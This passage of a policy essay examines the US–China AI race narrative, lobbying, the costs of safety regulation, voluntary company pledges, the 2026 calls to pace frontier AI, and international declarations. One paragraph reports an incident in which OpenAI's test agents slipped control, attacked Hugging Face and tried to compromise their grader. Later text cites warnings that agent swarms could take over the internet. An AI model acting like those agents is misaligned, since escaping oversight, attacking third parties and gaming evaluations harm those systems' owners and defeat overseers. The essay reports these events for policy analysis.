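A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim gives the most detailed history of how the claim spread. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper. They traced the claim through advertisements, testimony, essays and company submissions since 2017, and compared what the speakers said with what they stood to gain. In January 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon afterwards started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project"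 for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The industry also pays for campaigns. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's lead. The project's head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that it thinks would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has two such committees of its own.

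A history like this shows that people with money at stake repeat the claim, but not how much the money matters. Nobody counted how often the same companies lobbied without mentioning China, as the Chamber of Commerce did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds "AI nationalism" alongside other arguments, including Altman's that new laws should spare small companies. The four researchers accept that some people who warn of a race sincerely believe in it. The researchers also have connections of their own. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic and paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy on China. Transformer discloses this funding.

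Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, blames "US-associated actors" for the AI race story, and many of these actors are outside the industry. In their literature review, He and Heeks attribute the "AI cold war" story largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security, but they also report the criticism that the story serves technology firms and defence contractors. Companies probably amplify a fear that US officials would have anyway.

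The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". But Andreessen has an interest in seeming persuasive, and lobbyists may be copying one another. They also used the argument about China to push for the moratorium, and failed to get it.

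AI and chip companies disagree about what winning the race requires. At an event in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, answered that exporting American technology could also be good, as reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Both had a commercial interest, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Amodei, however, used the race to argue for limiting chip sales. Appeals to the race seem to count against rules that restrain American companies and in favour of rules that restrain Chinese ones.

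### Would safety rules lose the lead?

Abiri, a law professor, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the idea that a country should give up safety rules in order to win the AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of speed now produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly regulated AI takes away.

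On whether a lead can last, he points to how quickly Chinese models closed most of the gap. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Thirteen months later it was 1.7 percent ahead, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published models, theft and researchers who change jobs, and computing costs keep falling.

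Some of these gaps shrank because the best models were all approaching full marks, at which point a test can no longer separate them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. American companies were still ahead in models, chips and computing power in September 2026, according to Business Standard. The overall lead has therefore lasted, even though Chinese companies soon match any particular American model. A small gap can also support the opposite conclusion from Abiri's, because if America is only months ahead, a delay of months is enough to lose first place. Abiri would reply that first place is worth little if it is so easily lost.

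The evidence that good rules needn't slow anyone down comes mostly from other industries, and it is uneven. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial firms test new products under supervision and cut authorisation time by 40 percent, but that scheme lightened an existing burden rather than adding a new one. He also cites American drug regulation, where the typical review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator more resources and deadlines. That is a great improvement for a drug company, but a ten-month review would be a disaster for an AI company.

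Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies release chatbots to the public, although appeals to the AI race often imply that it leaves its companies unregulated. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had complained that Biden's executive order on AI "hamstrung" American companies when China would obviously not do the same to its own. A badly prepared review can cause long delays, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months. Most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standardized.

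The American laws now in force require much less. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of the safety tests in SB 53 and similar bills. It puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test models, at $5 million and $15 million. It allows $25 million for a large company to do the same, and expects the next big model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told the blogger that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the true figure nearer to 1 percent. Outside audits and devices to track the location of chips, which campaigners may ask for next, might add another 1 percent.

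An extra cost of 2 percent would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to 9.8 times. The post equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the extra cost would shorten that lead by three to six days.

These numbers are rough, and their main weakness is that delay is harder to estimate than money. A company that must wait a month for test results loses a month of sales, though it can keep developing its next model. If American companies had to wait six months for each release, as Baidu did, they would lose between a quarter and a half of a lead of one to two years. The lead time lost therefore ranges from days under disclosure rules to about six months under slow licensing, and appealing to the AI race without distinguishing the two is misleading.

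Rules on how people use AI give more reason to worry than rules on how companies build it. The blog post cites Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, warn the people affected and let them appeal. These duties fall on thousands of organisations with no AI experts, and some may decide not to use AI. The author believes China expects to trail in models for a decade and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A country that led in models but hardly used them could lose that contest. Abiri himself concedes that rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

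AEI reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing that it was "essential for the United States to maintain a decisive lead". Someone who thinks the stakes are that high may reasonably refuse even a six-day delay. But for the same reason, they ought to favour tight security at AI companies and strict control of chips, which would protect far more of the lead than dropping a requirement to publish safety policies.

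Limits on American AI development might also slow Chinese developers, who train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a process called distillation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares them to a water skier behind a speedboat, according to Business Standard. This weakens the claim that American limits would let China race ahead. The gap could still narrow, because Chinese developers might keep advancing for a while after American ones slowed down, and China has researchers and chips of its own.

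Whether being first makes a country safer depends on what AI can do and who gets hold of it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Abiri thinks the reverse, because powerful models released without safeguards also help hostile states, hackers and people who want biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that foreign groups, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for hacking and influence operations. These groups did not need to win the race to use an American company's models. That supports rules against misuse, but nobody has good evidence on how Hegseth's two risks compare in war.

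### What the public thinks

Most surveys suggest that if race appeals work on officials, it is not because they work on voters. After at least eight years of warnings about China, roughly 8 in 10 Americans are worried about the security risks of unchecked AI, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents want more regulation, according to polling cited by Business Standard in September 2026. Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules.

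People who favour rules in general might change their minds on hearing that a particular rule would help China. Only an experiment can test this properly, and few researchers have tried one. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, included an early example in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short texts about an AI arms race with China, or none of them:

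- One text argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a national security official.
- Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave a similar warning but appealed to common humanity, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. The nationalist text did not clearly change either answer. The text with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by about a quarter but did not clearly increase support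 for cooperation.

The experiment doesn't establish that fear of war persuades people more than fear of China. It compared three texts on two questions, and one clear result out of six could be partly luck. The nationalist text may have failed because people had already heard its message. The experiment also took place before most Americans had used a chatbot, and its questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, so it can't show whether appealing to the AI race turns people against a domestic safety law.

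The survey is even weaker evidence about officials. Respondents read one paragraph from a stranger and have nothing to lose by any answer, while a senator hears the same claim for years from donors, generals and company heads, some with access to secret intelligence. He also knows that an opponent can blame him if China pulls ahead, and he may repeat the claim because it is useful, without believing it. Researchers could learn more by sending legislators' offices different versions of a letter about the same bill, some mentioning China and some not, and comparing the replies, though a polite reply is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote.

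## AI companies: their pledges and the 2026 proposals to slow down

AI companies can accept limits before a law requires them. The largest developers have signed several sets of voluntary pledges since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of some of these companies called for AI development to slow down. The companies' record on the earlier pledges gives some idea of what to expect after these calls.

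Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made the first set of pledges to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included having outsiders probe the companies' models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

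The companies did worst on protecting weights, averaging 17 percent. A company worried about China ought to have found this the easiest promise to keep, because stolen weights would give a rival the finished model. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, which meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, and some of the eleven built few models of their own. The scores therefore measure how much companies disclosed, and the White House had set up no other way to check whether they kept their promises.

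The scores also can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did, so Wang and colleagues wanted future pledges to require companies to report those changes.

### Promises in Seoul and Brussels

Sixteen companies made a bolder promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and explain what level of risk it would not tolerate. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

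Twelve companies published frameworks, which Lily Stelling and colleagues graded in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capability at which it would stop development. Without a stated limit, nobody can show that a company has passed it. The criteria were stricter than the text agreed in Seoul, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke its promise.

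Some companies also made their safety commitments depend on what other developers did. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 and promised to announce any use of it. Both clauses applied to any other developer, American or foreign.

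In July 2025 the European Commission offered companies another voluntary text, a code of practice that gives developers of general-purpose AI a recognised way to show that they are obeying the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it, though Google worried that it could harm Europe's competitiveness. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He warned that it would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hold back European businesses, but did not mention China. Meta must still obey the Act, though it will have to show compliance in another way.

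### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, presents the company's own version of the national-imperative narrative. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and adopts AI faster at home. Democracies then set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States does none of this, and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic thought American models were at least several months ahead and that the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It disliked the word "race" because it saw no finish line after which one side would have won.

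Anthropic also argued that a large American lead would make AI safer. It said that if Chinese companies were close behind, American ones would feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would ease that pressure and give Washington a better chance of useful safety talks with Beijing. Anthropic added that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

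These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but weak evidence that a longer lead over China would make American companies more careful, because those companies also compete with each other. That November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). They would still be competing with each other if they had a two-year lead over China.

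### The September essay

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, while testing their hacking skills. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) reports that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. The pause was fairly short, since Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked a version of Astra as one of the two best public models that November.

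More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, and Amodei himself, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. On 12 September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. If companies gained an extra year or two and spent it on safety research, he thought, they could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

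1. Every frontier company admits outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, and gives them the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish unfavourable findings, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).
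2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This needs the government's help, because American antitrust law may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. For China, Amodei described four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

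He did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he combined the plan with restrictions on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures against theft and distillation.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. The main dissenter was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down.

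### Trump's answer

President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Beijing also dismissed the essay.

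Trump was right that America was ahead. But his conclusion also depends on the assumption that any slowdown would make the country lose its lead, and the evidence for that is much weaker. His government had not always put speed first. In June, according to Parekh, it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

Trump was also willing to ask the companies for safety checks. On 29 September, a little over two weeks after the essay, he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign,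 according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing in it is legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so outsiders may find it as hard to compare their conduct as they did after 2023. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. Even Huang could sign it, which suggests that race-minded people found checks easier to accept than delay.

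### A draft bill and a second essay

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Amodei had publicly fought the moratorium on state laws in 2025. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

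Amodei's public position six weeks later was stricter on all three points. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
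- Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators.
- A company that had built a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless its safety measures had kept up. The essay gave no figures for these levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

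States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for carelessness. The protests over the leaked bill may have changed Anthropic's mind, or the company may find it easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill. The text it next sends to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to let the company protect the weights better and make the model more reliable. He said that the delay was not caused by any incident and might last longer.

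| | Proposed | Promised | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | In every frontier company, by law | By Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Slower training | Regulators can stop unsafe training | Anthropic will wait beyond January if its security isn't ready | Anthropic's next model delayed; smaller experiments continue |
| Limit on AI-built AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Nothing permanent | A 14-day trial at Anthropic |
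| Agreement among companies | Common limits on pace | Regular meetings on standards, under the accord | No limit on pace |
| Agreement with China | Four levels, up to a full pause | Nothing by the companies | No limit on development |
| Federal law | Five principles | Amodei will make it a priority | Not passed |

Anthropic has therefore taken action, but most of it is reversible. Diario TI reports that Amodei called the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the smaller experiments make up for part of the delay, but far from all of it. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

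The evaluators seem to have less access than originally promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the idea, concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Even partial outside access is an improvement on 2023, when the White House relied on whatever the companies chose to publish.

### Restraint with a condition

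Trump and Amodei both believe that the United States must stay ahead of China. Trump treats this as a reason not to slow down at all. Amodei treats the lead as something the country can spend, as long as enough of it remains. In January he had argued that limits on chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully (Observer, *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks*, 2026). The same race claim can therefore support a refusal or an offer. What separates the two is a simple sum:

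lead afterwards = lead now − delay + any slowing of the rival.

Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of that lead if the whole American industry copied it and China did not slow down. A legal wait of 90 days could use up nearly half, and companies would face it again with each big advance. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", the opposite of Amodei's conclusion.

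Whether the United States can safely slow down depends on how small a lead is still safe. In May Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By that standard the United States had no lead to spare in September, when Amodei proposed to slow down. Without an agreed figure, a company or a president can declare at any time that the lead has become too short for further restraint.

American competitors leave a company less room to slow down. If Anthropic is three months ahead of another American company, it loses almost half of its lead by delaying six weeks, which is why Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the first essay, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would remove this problem by making every frontier company in the country slow down together, leaving China as the only competitor to worry about.

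### Self-interest

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the first essay appeared, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company calling for a slower race was the one winning it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but observes that it was not strong enough to make him delay the offering (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

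The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the harsher charge that the rules would protect established companies by burdening new ones with paperwork. The magazine also doubts the evaluators' independence because, it says, Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

The charge about newcomers is weaker than it looks, because Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier. A small start-up would be exempt until it became a serious competitor. The rules would then apply just when it most threatened the leaders, but by then it would probably have plenty of money. The suspicion that Anthropic wants to preserve its own lead is also hard to reconcile with the support of Altman and Musk, whose companies would remain behind it. All three companies might still gain from an agreement that spared them the cost of competing,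 which is why antitrust law forbids most such agreements.

Karpf's better argument is that Anthropic's September offer included monitoring but no penalties. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. The second essay partly answers this argument by proposing that regulators be able to block models, though this will mean little unless Congress passes such a law. Amodei has also said that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

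### Can a country slow down and stay ahead?

The New Indian Express finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, in which he urges the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The newspaper applies the leader-and-laggard model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Amodei wrote three paragraphs about denying China chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing.

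The two aims conflict less than this suggests, because Chinese developers get so much help from American progress, through distillation and in other ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It considers two ways to slow down:

- If American companies finished their models but held them back for another six months, Chinese ones would have about six months less of new material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.
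- If the government limited computing power or the use of AI in research, the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in computing power at about 16 times, or four doublings, so a country that gave up half of its computing power would still be three doublings ahead.

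These estimates are uncertain, and the first option delays the public's access to AI without slowing research. But the estimates weaken Trump's assumption that if America slowed down, China would overtake it.

The conflict is sharper in diplomacy. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* objected to the employees' letter on the grounds that nobody could inspect AI development in China, so an agreement would slow only the United States. It compared such an agreement to the Paris climate agreement, and senators had made a similar complaint about Kyoto. The missile talks that Amodei cites as a precedent don't help his case much here, because the satellites that could count missile launchers can't tell whether an AI system in a data centre is training its successor.

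His language may also have made an agreement harder to reach. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, complained in a letter to The Straits Times that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" (Falcucci, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). Tough words about China may have been necessary to get a hearing in Washington, as the Joint Chiefs' safeguards were in 1963, but Trump turned the proposal down.

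### Too little for the danger

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Six weeks is a short delay if Amodei is right that AI agents might soon take over the internet. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the second essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Infobae had already observed in September that Anthropic offered only to let others watch it, while any actual slowdown always depended on someone else. The six-week delay has since partly addressed that complaint.

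Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included China. That would remove the first objection but not the other two, which do not concern rivals. In September Amodei had put a full pause at the top of his list of possible agreements with China, but by November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

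## International declarations, European law and military AI

Governments had been issuing joint statements about AI for almost three years when company heads asked them to slow its development. Most of these statements are not binding, so a government that refuses to sign one either fears that stricter rules will follow or has reasons unrelated to the AI race.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

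In November 2023 Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks and meet again. Rivalry did not stop the United States and China from signing, though the United States had tightened its controls on chip sales to China two weeks earlier. But the declaration did not require anyone to test, delay or withhold a model.

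China signed the declaration at the February 2025 Paris summit, hosted by France and India, but the United States and Britain did not (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The text was no more demanding than the Bletchley declaration. Its 61 signatories made it a priority that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Dawn, 2025, *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration*).

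JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry. He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and he warned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states. He was appealing to the AI race, and he was right that America led it. But his complaint about regulation fits the EU's AI Act much better than the summit's statement, which regulated nothing. Many of the people responsible for the Act were in the room. The new administration may also have disliked the statement's wording. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* describes the text as an agreement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Trump had just begun to dismantle diversity and climate programmes.

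Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson quoted in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Downing Street gave the same explanation in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, struggled to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with, and Britain had an obvious interest in not annoying a new American president. Still, others also thought the text too weak. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, and Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. A count of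 signatures does not distinguish a government that wanted fewer rules from one that said it wanted clearer ones.

A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed the final declaration. It was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The Trump administration was evidently willing to sign a multilateral text on AI if it liked the theme and the text imposed no obligations.

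### The United Nations and Trump's speech

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI, and a regular dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern it. Neither can make rules, but the United States still objected to the whole idea. According to Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, Kratsios told the Security Council in September that the UN would not dictate American AI policy and that the United States would always lead the world in AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

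President Trump went further in his address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's first essay. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now wanted everyone to call "super intelligence". RedState's *Trump* (2026) prints the passage in which he repeated that whoever won AI would win and said that America led China "by a lot". He said he would not stifle something that might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that if anything went wrong, the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in".

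The lead in model quality was only about six months. RedState supported the claim by counting data centres, around 5,000 in the United States against 376 in China, but this is a poor measure of AI capacity because it counts a small server building and a vast AI facility equally. The speech also contained an argument unrelated to China. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump said AI's critics were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Someone who believes the danger is a hoax would reject the rules even if no rival existed.

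Trump distrusted international bodies long before he took an interest in AI. He has twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement on climate, and he ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office. Brimmer (2025), in *Trump’s UN Speech Puts the Benefits of Global Cooperation at Risk*, read his 2025 address as a rejection of international cooperation in general. Yet in the same address he asked countries to stop developing biological and nuclear weapons, and said that an AI-powered verification system might help, according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). The ban on biological weapons has had no inspectors since it was agreed in 1972, so such a system would fill a real gap if it worked. Trump's objection seems to be to foreigners limiting American AI, since a week after his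 2026 speech he was asking American companies to accept audits under an accord of his own.

Shortly before the speech, more than 20 countries, mostly European, had called for binding safeguards on frontier models. Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that neither the United States nor China joined them.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

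- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks would change the most, because most developers still decide for themselves what outsiders may see. None of the four limits how capable a model may become. Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, rather than appealing to a rival. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In terms of the game described earlier, Burnham was trying to raise every government's estimate of the chance of a shared catastrophe.

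The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham wanted the deal in place by the leaders' summit in November 2027 but admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute planned to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or reduce it to another Delhi declaration. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Even if the United States signed, it would have trouble doing its share of the checking because it spends so little on testing frontier models. The American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

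### Europe postpones its own law

Unlike the summit texts, the EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies. It came into force in August 2024, but its rules were to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The longest list of duties covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that control medical devices. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026 and the rest a year later.

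By then, European leaders had grown worried about falling behind. In a September 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China in advanced technology, and that its rules made it harder for young companies to grow. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay itself in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

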